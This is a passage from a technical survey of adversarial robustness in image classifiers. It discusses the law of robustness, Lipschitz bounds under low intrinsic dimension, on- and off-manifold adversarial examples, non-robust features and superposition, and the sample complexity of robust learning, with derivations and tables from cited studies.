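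These results do not refute the prediction, because with a loss of 18 percentage points, one can still argue that good robust models don't exist yet. But the prediction ranges from 3 × 10^7 to 10^11 parameters, depending on the choice of n and d. Such classifiers are usually trained on an ImageNet collection of about 1.2 million images, not 14 million. With that n and Pope and colleagues' dimension estimates of 26 to 43, nd is only 30 to 50 million, which most of the 17 models exceed.

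Results on CIFAR-10 also suggest that factors other than network size limit robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a network with 79 million parameters that kept 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, one point more than the previous best, which had 267 million. Both sizes are far above nd, which is 1.3 million for 50,000 images and d = 26. A larger network trained on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic, reached 73.7%, which is 20 points below its accuracy on unaltered images.

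The theorem's constants are too weak to settle the matter. Peter's explicit version of the law, for a distribution of dimension d, is

L ≥ (ε/512) · √(nd/(cQ)),

where Q is p times a logarithmic factor, plus a small term for the probability of failure. Peter also proves that fitting below the noise level at all requires Q to exceed nε²/1024. Substituting this into the bound shows that the guaranteed value of L can never be higher than √(d/c)/16. With d = 20 and c = 1, that is 0.28. Yet in a ball of radius 1, any function that fits one label of −1 and one of 1 already has a constant of at least 1.

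The explicit theorem also requires nε² to be at least 4,096·log(16/δ), where δ is the probability of failure. For MNIST with δ = 0.1, ε must be at least 0.59, but if 2% of two-class labels were wrong, the whole noise level would be only about 0.08. Peter does not claim that the constants are optimal, and a better proof might improve them. For now, the law describes how size and smoothness trade off, and taking a parameter count from it requires assuming that the unknown constants are near 1.

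### Fitting noise without isoperimetry

Wu and colleagues drop isoperimetry and assume only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. A function with Lipschitz constant L can vary by at most 2L over this ball, which gives a weaker concentration inequality that does not depend on dimension. The rest of the proof still holds and gives a Lipschitz constant of at least about ε√(n/p). This is consistent with n parameters being enough for a smooth fit, but a lower bound cannot prove that they are.

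They describe the result as confirming the two-layer conjecture for weights of limited size. But the conjectured bound depends on the number of neurons, and each neuron has about D parameters, so √(n/p) is smaller than the conjectured bound by a factor of about √D.

Their second bound holds regardless of the number of parameters. Any function that fits the data below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least about ε·n^(1/D). This is because neighbours among n points in a D-dimensional ball are typically no more than about n^(−1/D) apart, and noise gives many of them different labels. For D = 3,072 and n = 50,000, n^(1/D) is only 1.004, so the bound doesn't rule out a smooth fit.

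It becomes one if the intrinsic dimension replaces D, and the covering argument does carry over. Wu and colleagues use the dimension only to bound the covering number of the inputs, which for a manifold of volume V is about V/η^d at radius η. Putting this into their calculation for d ≥ 3 gives a bound of order

ε · (n/V)^(1/d).

This step is again a derivation, not a theorem from their paper. Their version of the covering argument assumes that the inputs form a connected set, so it would have to be applied to each piece separately if the data lie in several pieces. The argument needs f to be smooth only on the support of the data, because it never uses the values of f elsewhere.

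Low dimension therefore makes the first law less strict and the second stricter. The table uses n = 50,000, V = 1 and a network with p = 1 million parameters, and ignores ε, logarithms and constant factors.

| Dimension | Parameters for a constant of order 1 (nd) | √(nd/p) | n^(1/d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 154 million | 12.4 | 1.004 |
| 100 | 5 million | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 1 million | 1.0 | 1.7 |
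| 5 | 250,000 | 0.5 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 150,000 | 0.4 | 37 |

A larger network could still be smoother at d = 100, but at d = 5 the crowding of the data keeps the Lipschitz constant near 9 however many parameters are added. For this network the two bounds cross at a dimension of about 37, above the estimates of 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10. The crossing point depends on V and on the constants in the bounds, which are again poor. With the constants that Wu and colleagues prove, an exact fit to coin-flip labels at d = 20 guarantees only L ≥ 0.002. But a direct estimate supports the order of magnitude. The points are about 0.58 apart, so fitting neighbours labelled −1 and 1 requires a slope of about 3.4.

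Wu and colleagues conclude that too much data can hurt robustness, and suggest using fewer examples or adding input coordinates to spread them out. A less wasteful remedy is to avoid fitting the noise, because both laws apply only to networks whose training error is below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training at that level could remove the need for a large network, and cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter in which early stopping helped robust networks.

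### From smooth fitting to robust accuracy

A small Lipschitz constant on the training data does not imply robust accuracy on new data, and Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between the two a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) approaches the problem through the *robust error*, the worst squared error within a distance ρ of each input. If a function has training error e and Lipschitz constant L, its robust training error is at most (√e + Lρ)². Its robust test error is at least σ², because even the ordinary test error cannot be lower.

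Suppose σ² = 0.25 and a network with L = 1 fits every label exactly. For ρ = 0.14, its robust training error is at most 0.02, but its robust test error is at least 0.25. Smoothness keeps the network's predictions near the training labels under small perturbations, even when those labels are wrong, so the robust training error greatly overstates how robust the network is.

More and colleagues use this gap to recover the n^(1/D) bound for robust errors. They also derive a bound that depends on ρ for functions with small robust error, and conclude that the order of the Lipschitz constant changes for these functions. That conclusion seems too strong. As n grows, the new bound levels off at (σ − √(σ² − ε))/ρ, or about 3.6 in the example, while the bound of Wu and colleagues applies to the same functions and keeps growing. The new result is therefore a weaker lower bound and doesn't show that the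 order changes.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which they call class stability. Rescaling a classifier's scores leaves this distance unchanged. Under isoperimetry, a classifier that fits noisy labels has a stability of at most about √(p/(nd)), so stability of order 1 again takes about nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks were more stable, and stability rose along with test accuracy, while measures based on the size of the weights were largely uninformative.

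The theorem of von Berg and colleagues adds little for a classifier that gives each of two answers half the time on a single isoperimetric distribution. The signed distance to the decision boundary has Lipschitz constant 1, so its average size is at most 2√(c/d), however many parameters the classifier has. Stability can be high only if nearly all the data get the same answer or the classes form separate pieces. Von Berg and colleagues say that their framework extends to mixtures of such pieces.

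Robust accuracy on new data can require much larger networks than either law. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, prove that for some classification problems on a d-dimensional manifold, the robust test error stays above a fixed constant unless the network's size is exponential in d. They also construct robust networks whose size is exponential in roughly d·log D instead of D, so low intrinsic dimension still helps a great deal. A network with nd parameters has only enough to put a bump around each of n training points, while the number of small regions where a new input can fall grows exponentially with d.

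## Does smoothness on the data prevent adversarial examples?

Smoothness on the data limits how quickly a classifier's score changes along the manifold, but not how quickly it changes when an image leaves the manifold. It therefore rules out only small adversarial perturbations that stay on the manifold, and most of the evidence suggests that adversarial examples lie off it.

### Attacks on and off the manifold

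Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this on a manifold they built. Their FONTS dataset contains 28-by-28-pixel images of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They also used the handwritten characters of EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, whose manifolds they had to approximate.

They first ran an ordinary attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For each adversarial example on FONTS, they searched for the nearest picture that the same letter and typeface could produce. This was almost always the original picture, so the attack had moved almost perpendicularly to the manifold. They found a similar result on EMNIST, using the 50 nearest neighbours of each picture as a crude local manifold.

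The perpendicular angle is weaker evidence than it sounds, because FONTS has six continuous factors and 784 pixels, so even a random change would have on average less than 1% of its squared length along the manifold. The angle shows that the attack can succeed without the tangent directions, but not that it systematically excludes them.

A second attack gives better evidence. It changes the numbers from which a picture is generated, so the altered picture stays on the manifold (or on a generative network's approximation of it). The attack counts only if the picture's true class stays the same. Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples of this kind much harder to obtain, and the changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

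They then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, most clearly on FONTS and EMNIST, while the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could occur naturally and that the network misclassifies, so it is a test error found by deliberate search. More data corrects such errors but provides almost no information about the directions normal to the manifold.

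The networks were small, and outside FONTS some of the generated pictures were off the true manifold. For example, one supposedly on-manifold letter A was visibly malformed. But the pattern was clear on FONTS, which doesn't have this problem.

### A decision boundary that clings to the data

If adversarial examples lie just off the manifold, the decision boundary must pass very close to it. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a model of how this happens. In their experiment, a network learned to separate red and blue points scattered over a horizontal sheet in the middle of a cube. The boundary was a nearly horizontal sheet close to the data, with shallow dimples that passed below the red points and above the blue ones, rather than the vertical walls one might expect.

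A red point may be far from the nearest blue point, but its distance from the boundary is only the depth of a dimple. This would explain why adversarial changes are so small and why they look like noise rather than the target class.

According to Shamir and colleagues, the boundary first moves towards the manifold as a whole, then forms the dimples. They saw both phases in two and three dimensions. For a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, they found that the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. This fall fits their account, but the distance was already small before training, and it would also fall if the network's slopes grew faster than its margins for any other reason.

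They also split adversarial changes into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, using an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them) to approximate the manifold. In their examples from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the part along the manifold made visibly meaningful changes, such as starting to open the loops of an 8 to make a 2, or colouring the grass under a plane blue to make a ship. These changes hardly affected the network's scores, while the perpendicular part alone was almost enough to change its answer. Attacks restricted to perpendicular directions needed only slightly larger changes than unrestricted attacks, but attacks along the manifold needed much larger ones.

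### Why training leaves the normal directions steep

Shamir and colleagues suggest that networks develop steep normal slopes because these make the labels easier to fit. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that steep slopes can arise even when they don't help fit the labels. The slopes can be left over from the random initial weights, like the coefficient of z in the plane example.

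They study a network with m neurons,

N(x) = u₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + … + u_m·ReLU(w_m·x),

whose answer is the sign of N. Every coordinate of each weight vector w_i starts as a random Gaussian number with variance 1/D. The output weights u_i are +1/√m or −1/√m at random, and training leaves them fixed. The data lie in a flat subspace P of dimension d that passes through the origin, so there are ℓ = D − d normal directions.

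Each w_i affects the loss only through its dot products with the training inputs, so gradient descent changes w_i only by adding multiples of those inputs. Every input lies in P, so training never changes ŵ_i, the part of w_i perpendicular to P, from its random starting value.

At a data point x₀, a neuron is active if w_i·x₀ is positive, and the gradient of N is the sum of u_i·w_i over the active neurons. Its normal part is the sum of u_i·ŵ_i. Which neurons are active depends only on the trained parts of the weights, so the ŵ_i in this sum are still independent random vectors. If k neurons are active, each of the ℓ normal coordinates of the sum is Gaussian with variance k/(mD), and the expected squared length is kℓ/(mD). A sum of ℓ squared Gaussians like this one falls below half its average with probability at most e^(−ℓ/16). With at least the remaining probability,

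length of the normal part of the gradient ≥ √(kℓ/(2mD)).

CIFAR-10 has D = 3,072. If the data fill a flat subspace with d = 26, then ℓ = 3,046. With half the neurons active, the lower bound on the slope is √(0.5 × 3,046/6,144), or about 0.50, and the typical slope is 0.70. The probability that the slope is below the bound is less than 10^−82.

If an image's coordinates have a typical size of 1, its length is √3,072 ≈ 55. The average slope between two images 55 apart with scores of 5 and −5 is only 0.18, about a quarter of the leftover slope. The bound doesn't depend on the number of training examples or on the network's smoothness within P. This fits the finding of Stutz and colleagues that more data barely affected ordinary attacks.

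### How large a change flips the label?

Dividing a score of 5 by the typical slope of 0.70 suggests that a change of length 7 would flip the answer, about an eighth of the image's length. But the slope might level off along the way, so Melamed and colleagues prove a separate theorem. For a positive score, they move the input along the sum of the ŵ_i of neurons with negative output weights, minus the sum for neurons with positive ones. This raises the inputs of the neurons that lower the score and reduces the inputs of the others. When ℓ is much larger than m, the random vectors ŵ_i are so nearly perpendicular that these effects hardly interfere. A change z in this direction flips the answer, and its length is at most

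8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(D/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weights oppose the current answer. The same direction, or its reverse, works for every data point, and only the length differs.

The constants make this bound weak for small images. If k′ is a quarter of m, the length is at most 45 times the score. For a score of 5, that is about 227, four times the length of the CIFAR-10 image. The theorem also requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²D), which permits at most eight neurons at this size.

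The bound improves relative to an image's length as D grows, because the length grows like √D while scores stay small. Scores stay small because the training loss becomes nearly flat once they are moderately large, so training effectively stops. For a 150,528-dimensional ImageNet picture of length 388, the bound for a score of 5 is still about 226, and the theorem covers about 200 neurons. The theorem therefore establishes a trend but doesn't establish the size of attacks on practical networks.

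### Two ways to flatten the normal directions

The first remedy is to start with smaller weights. If each coordinate of w_i starts with standard deviation β, the normal slope is at most β·√(2kℓ/m), with the same high probability. The usual β is 1/√D. Reducing it to 1/(√2·D) guarantees, with that probability, a slope of at most 1/√D. For CIFAR-10, this makes β 78 times smaller and limits the slope to 0.018.

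The other is *L2 regularisation*, which adds (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. At each training step with step size η, this multiplies every ŵ_i by 1 − ηλ. The data term of the loss has no gradient with respect to the normal weights, so they shrink towards zero. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the 78-fold reduction takes about 87,000 steps, or about 220 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128.

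Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in a three-layer network, using points on a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions and MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Dividing the first layer's initial weights by larger factors made both off-subspace and unrestricted attacks harder but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace. Neither remedy requires locating the subspace, but both work by flattening the network where there are no data, which smoothness on the data does not require.

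Photographs don't fit the theorem's assumption exactly. Melamed and colleagues report that 98 directions hold 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10 and 216 hold 95%. The rest is spread over more than 2,800 directions in which the data vary a little, so training does change the weights along them, and this can make the classifier more vulnerable. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective* (2016) shows that a classifier's boundary can tilt along a direction of low variance until adversarial examples become arbitrarily strong, without affecting its performance. In its experiments, support vector machines overfitted the training data in this way when regularisation was weak, while very strong regularisation minimised the problem. Whether Melamed and colleagues' theorem extends to curved manifolds is an open question.

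### How much of the space does a network call "cat"?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the whole region of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. For CIFAR-10, this means every input to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample the region, they start from random static and change the pixels in the direction that raises the probability until it passes 0.9.

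Their main measure of dimension is the *participation ratio*. If λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the ratio is

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

The ratio equals 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others. The table gives approximate ratios for the regions and for natural images of the same kind.

| Network | Ambient dimension | Confident region | Natural images |
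|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | 3,060 | 10 |
| The most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers | 3,072 | 250 | 10 |
| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | 20 |
| ResNet50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | 20 |

For CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, a prompt of random letters gave about the same ratio as "a photo of a bedroom". The two-nearest-neighbour method estimated a dimension of at least 500 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and about 20 for natural images.

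Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower ratios, and the regions with lower ratios were farther from random noise. Samples from most regions looked like noise, but in a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples from the classes with the lowest ratios were recognisable, including a deer from a region with a ratio of 80. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become robust until these regions have dimensions close to those of natural images.

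### What the participation ratio measures

A basic objection to reading these figures as dimensions is that a classifier's probabilities are continuous, so each confident region, such as the one a network labels "9", has the full dimension D. The true dimension is 3,072 for all 18 networks, including the robust ones.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that even a perfectly robust classifier must be correct throughout a tube around the data manifold, and that this tube has the same dimension as the ambient space. People also recognise a cat in a slightly grainy photograph, so the set of images they would call cats is also 3,072-dimensional, and natural photographs of cats are only a thin part of it.

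The participation ratio measures how evenly a region spreads at a large scale. Suppose a region has a standard deviation of 1 in ten directions and 0.116 in each of the other 3,062. Its dimension is 3,072, but its participation ratio is about 250, the value for the most robust networks. With a standard deviation of 0.01 in the other directions, the ratio would be 10.6. So a low ratio can indicate a thin tube around a low-dimensional core, and a ratio near D indicates a region about equally wide in every direction.

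The ratio can be close to D even for a one-dimensional set. For example, points along the Gray-code curve, which visits every corner of the cube, vary almost equally in all D coordinates.

The sampling method also accounts for part of the link between a high participation ratio and a short distance from static. Random static has a participation ratio of D, so if a short move is enough to reach the region, the samples are still mostly static and keep a ratio near D. The finding is still informative for the ordinary classifier, because if a small change to static can produce a confident "cat", the network must be steep far from any data.

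The thresholds complicate comparisons between networks. Robust networks give probabilities of only 60% to 70% on test images they classify correctly, so a cutoff of 0.9 excludes most real photographs of the class. For CLIP, the cutoff is a similarity of 0.6, about twice what natural images reach. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a constant changes which inputs pass the cutoff but doesn't change its answers, so its robust accuracy stays the same. The correlation across the 18 networks may therefore partly reflect how confident they are, and it does not show that lowering the ratio would make a network robust.

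### Can training neglect improbable inputs?

Some researchers have recently taken the opposite view, that inputs far from the manifold hardly matter because they almost never occur. In *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) train classifiers on datasets in which some classes are rare. Adversarial training alters each training image to raise the loss, then trains the network to label the altered image correctly. Their version adds a penalty, weighted by λ, on alterations that move the network's internal features away from those typical of the class.

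They state a theorem about the *robust risk*, the average over the data of the worst loss within distance ε of each input. According to the theorem, the robust risk exceeds their training objective by at most a term of order 1/λ. The proof splits the risk into a part from attacks that stay near the manifold and a part from attacks that leave it. It bounds the second part by ρ times the largest possible loss, where ρ is the probability that a point drawn from the data distribution lies far from the manifold.

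This reasoning is correct for inputs drawn at random from the natural distribution. If one natural input in a million falls far from the manifold, such inputs add at most a millionth of the largest loss to the average loss. Random noise pushes inputs off the manifold more often, but like the random changes in Jin and Rinard's method, it rarely points in the worst direction.

Smoothness on the data does not prevent adversarial examples when an attacker chooses the input. In the robust risk, the data distribution supplies only the starting image, and the attacker then picks the worst point nearby, however improbable that point is under the data distribution. In the plane example, with data between −1 and 1, a step of 0.011 off the axis can flip every answer, so the robust accuracy is zero even though ρ is also zero.

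The relevant probability is that of starting at a point from which an attack can succeed. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) defines the escape energy of a point on the manifold as the size of the smallest perturbation that takes it to the decision boundary, and measures the probability of the points whose escape energy is at most δ. The path to the boundary may run entirely outside the manifold.

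A second problem is that the proof adds the penalty to the attacker's gain, while the training objective subtracts it. Because of the subtraction, an attack that leaves the manifold by a penalised distance q can cause a loss up to λq above the objective's value. The possible gap grows with λ instead of shrinking. For very large λ, off-manifold attacks have no effect on the objective.

The method may still be useful. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class has 100 times as many images as its smallest, it kept 55.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, which can leave the manifold, compared with 52.6% for the best competing method. This may be because the penalty applies to internal features rather than pixels, so training can still include many images off the image manifold. On CIFAR-100, the penalty alone raised robust accuracy only from 25.9% to 27.6%. Xian and colleagues reached 34.6% by combining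 it with a second technique that spreads the classes evenly.

### Features that predict but break easily

Some researchers explain adversarial examples without appealing to directions off the data manifold. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that images contain *non-robust features*, patterns that help to predict the class but that people overlook and a small change can reverse. On this view, the attack exploits something true that the network has learned about the data.

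Their best evidence is an experiment that Shamir and colleagues describe with two classes. A network is first trained to tell cats from guacamole. Each cat image is then altered slightly so that the network classifies it as guacamole, and each guacamole image so that the network classifies it as a cat. A new network is trained only on the altered images, with the first network's labels. Every label in this training set looks wrong to a person, yet the new network classifies unaltered images with good accuracy.

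Non-robust features explain this directly. In the guacamole pictures labelled "cat", the alterations add patterns that correlate with cats in real pictures, and the second network learns those patterns.

Shamir and colleagues explain this geometrically. The altered images lie slightly above or below the original manifold, and the new boundary first follows these shifted images, then bends back towards the original manifold and ends up close to the first network's boundary. But other boundaries also fit the training images. Let a cat be the point (x, z) = (1, 0) and guacamole (−1, 0), with a positive score meaning "cat". The altered images are (1, −0.02), labelled guacamole, and (−1, 0.02), labelled cat. The scores z + 0.01x and z − 0.01x both fit these labels, but the first classifies the original images correctly and the second gets both wrong. The second also fits the altered images with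 larger margins. The geometric explanation therefore depends on training producing the right boundary, which makes this experiment better evidence for non-robust features.

The two accounts have different consequences for smoothness. A pattern can help predict the class only if it varies between real images, so a limit on the Lipschitz constant on the support restricts how strongly a network can respond to such a pattern. The limit doesn't restrict the network's response to changes in directions in which the data never vary.

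The measurements of Shamir and colleagues cannot fully distinguish these cases. Their autoencoder removes fine detail when it compresses images, so any predictive pattern in that detail would count as perpendicular to the approximate manifold, even if it varied between real photographs. Shamir and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary. Salvatore and colleagues object that robust networks do more than ignore certain features, because the regions where these networks are confident shrink as a whole. But that objection relies on the participation ratio, which has the limitations described above.

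### Features that share directions

Another explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. If only a few features are active at a time, the overlaps cause only small errors, which the network can learn to suppress.

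An attacker can make the errors add up by choosing whether to nudge each feature up or down. If 100 features are represented by random directions in 20 dimensions, any two typically overlap by about 0.22. Nudging 99 of them by 0.05 each changes the input by a total length of only about 0.5. Before any correction, this moves the reconstruction of the remaining feature by about 99 × 0.05 × 0.22, or 1.1, although that feature's own input hasn't changed. Ordinary inputs have few active features, so this attack also moves away from typical data. Superposition can therefore be one reason why a network is steep off the data, as well as an alternative to the off-manifold account.

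Gorton and Lewis changed the amount of superposition in networks by varying how often features were active. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where pairs of features pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. In ResNet18, they could test only this effect of adversarial training. They used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a network's internal activity from a small number of features, and found that the reconstructions were more accurate for robust versions of the network, which is indirect evidence of less superposition. Nobody can change superposition directly in a network of this kind, so it remains unproven that superposition causes its adversarial examples.

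Attacks that transfer between networks are a useful test of all these explanations. An adversarial example made for one network often fools another that started from different weights, and Shamir and colleagues list this as the main fact their model doesn't explain. If leftover random weights were the only cause, the vulnerable directions of two networks would be almost unrelated. In 3,046 normal directions, the typical cosine between two random vectors is only about 0.018, so an attack on one network would hardly affect the other. Something that both networks learn from the data must also contribute, and non-robust features are a natural candidate.

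## If a robust classifier exists, why is it hard to learn?

Ordinary training can leave a network steep just off the data, but this does not show that every accurate classifier must be steep there. People recognise a cat in a slightly altered photograph, and Prach and Lampert take human vision as proof that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. A short mathematical argument gives the same conclusion whenever the classes are far enough apart. Finding such a classifier from a finite number of examples is still hard.

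### A classifier made of distances

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call data *r-separated* if any two points of different classes are at least 2r apart. For such data, they give each class k the score

f_k(x) = (distance from x to the nearest point of class k) / r

and pick the class with the lowest score. As with the distance scores for the two moons, each score is Lipschitz everywhere, here with a constant of at most 1/r. For a picture of a cat, the cat score is 0 and every other score is at least 2. A change shorter than r moves each score by less than 1, so the cat score stays below 1 and the others stay above 1. The classifier is therefore right at every data point and at every input closer than r to one.

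The argument works for any measure of distance. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, with values scaled from 0 to 1, because common attacks limit that difference.

| Dataset | Usual attack size ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between classes, training set | Smallest distance between classes, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
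| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Robustness at ε requires classes to be about 2ε apart, and all four datasets exceed that separation. In CIFAR-10, any two training pictures of different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 brightness steps in some colour value, while the usual attack can change each value by only 8. Of SVHN's 73,257 training pictures, the figure leaves out three that were very noisy or were duplicates with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes, had a few similar cases.

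These are distances between samples, so the supports of the classes may be closer together. CIFAR-10 pictures are far from nearly all other pictures, including those of their own class, so the wide gap between a cat and the nearest dog partly reflects how few pictures the dataset has. If a single picture can belong to two classes, r is zero.

### How concentrated must the data be?

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) relaxes the condition so that a few ambiguous pictures add little to the error. Suppose each class has a set that contains all but a fraction δ of the class's probability, and at most a fraction γ of the class's probability lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ at radius ε.

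They also prove a partial converse for D-dimensional inputs scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1. If a classifier has a robust error of at most δ, then at least one class has a share 1 − δ of its probability in a set whose volume is at most e^(−Dε) times that of the region the classifier assigns to the class. This is because the region has to contain every point within ε of the set, and when D is large, adding even a thin layer to a set multiplies its volume enormously.

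For CIFAR-10 images and the common radius of 36/255, the factor is about 1.6 × 10^−7. This is a weak restriction in high dimensions. When D = 3,072, shrinking a ball's radius by half a percent reduces its volume by about the same factor, and the smaller ball still has the full dimension D. Robustness therefore implies only the weakest form of the manifold hypothesis, that the data are concentrated.

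Pal and colleagues stress that their existence theorem provides no general method for finding the classifier. The distance classifier has the same limitation because it depends on the support of each class, which is unknown.

Trained networks tend to become robust on their training pictures but not on new ones. Yang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a method that penalises changes in the output near each training picture. Their smoothest network kept 91% accuracy under attack on the training set but only 49% on the test set. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the test figure to 52% and lowered the training figure to 79%. They conclude that the usual loss of accuracy in robust networks comes from current training methods, not from the task itself.

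### A tiny feature that gives away the label

Prach and Lampert prove that better training methods cannot always close this gap. They construct data for which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but n examples are too few to learn a robust one. The data have D coordinates, where D is log₂ n + 7, rounded up. They generate each example as follows.

1. Draw each of the first D − 1 coordinates at random from −1 and 1.
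2. Look up the label, −1 or 1, that a fixed rule φ gives to this pattern of signs. The rule can be any at all.
3. Set the last coordinate, z, to δ times the label, where δ is tiny.

The sign of z always gives the correct label, so a learner can be perfectly accurate without knowing φ. A robust classifier also exists, because patterns with different labels differ in at least one sign, which puts the classes at least 2 apart. The distance classifier therefore withstands any change shorter than 1.

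An attacker who can change the input by δ can set z to zero, so a robust classifier has to work out the label from the signs alone, which requires knowing φ. There are 2^(D−1) sign patterns, at least 64 times the number of training examples, so the training set contains at most 1/64 of them. For any other pattern, half of the rules that fit the training examples give the label 1 and half give −1. Averaged over all rules, any learner is therefore right about these patterns only half the time. Its average robust accuracy is at most 1/64 + 63/128, or about 50.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

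For n = 50,000, D is only 23 and there are about 4.2 million patterns. Each additional coordinate doubles the number of patterns, so the number of examples needed grows exponentially with D.

Like x + 100z in the earlier example, the fragile rule is smooth on the data but steep in directions off the data. Its score, z/δ, changes by 2 between points of different classes. Those points are at least 2 apart, so the score's Lipschitz constant on the support is at most 1, while its slope in the ambient space is 1/δ.

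Low intrinsic dimension doesn't help here either. The support is a finite set of points, so its dimension is zero, but the number of points grows exponentially with D, as does the length of the Gray-code curve.

The example's weakness is that it averages over every possible φ, and nearly all such rules are random tables with no pattern to learn. If φ were simple, such as the majority of the signs, a learner that looked for simple rules would need far fewer training examples. The labels of photographs presumably have a lot of structure, since people learn them.

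### When are more examples enough?

Prach and Lampert also prove an upper bound for attacks that limit the largest change to any coordinate. If some classifier is robust to changes of size δ, points of different classes are at least 2δ apart. They divide the unit cube into boxes with sides of δ. If a test point has a training example in its own box, the nearest-neighbour rule classifies it correctly under any change of up to about δ/2. With 37 times as many training examples as boxes, on average at least 99% of test points have a training example in their box.

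The cube has about (1/δ)^D boxes, which is far too many for images, but the proof involves only the occupied ones. For data on a d-dimensional manifold, the number of occupied boxes grows only like the covering number described earlier, though that is still far too large when d = 20.

For linear classifiers, the number of examples needed to learn robustly depends heavily on how well the classes are separated. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, consider data that some linear classifier labels correctly under every perturbation of size up to r. For some such distributions in D dimensions, any learner trained on n examples has robust error at least of order D/n, although its ordinary error can be of order 1/n. If the classes have an extra margin γ beyond r, the robust error can fall to order (Δ/γ)²/n, where Δ is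 the diameter of the data. This bound does not involve D.

In Prach and Lampert's example, the classes are 2 apart, far more than the perturbation of size δ that the attacker needs. Robust learning is still impossible there because the robust rule isn't linear. Extra separation helps when the robust rule is simple enough to find.

### Large and small features in CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert looked for similar tiny features in real pictures. They computed the principal components of CIFAR-10, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them, and kept only a chosen set. They then trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on what was left. Certified robust accuracy in the table is for a radius of 36/255, and guessing would score 10%.

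| Components kept | Share of variance (%) | Ordinary network, test accuracy (%) | 1-Lipschitz network, certified on training set (%) | 1-Lipschitz network, certified on test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 64 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 65 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 93 | 62 |

The last 2,560 components hold only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network can classify 85% of test pictures from them. Even the last 1,024, with 0.02% of the variance, gave 39% accuracy. A robust network can't use any of these components, even on the training set, because an attacker can erase them. As in the constructed example, a robust network has to ignore information that is useful to an ordinary one. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that training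 makes this worse, because a network that minimises its training error favours simple, easy-to-fit features over complex robust ones.

But the data only partly resemble the constructed example. The first 512 components are enough for 91% ordinary accuracy, so the small features add only three percentage points. With those 512 components, the robust network reached 89% certified accuracy on the training set and 61% on the test set. Most of its shortfall therefore comes from failing to generalise from the larger features.

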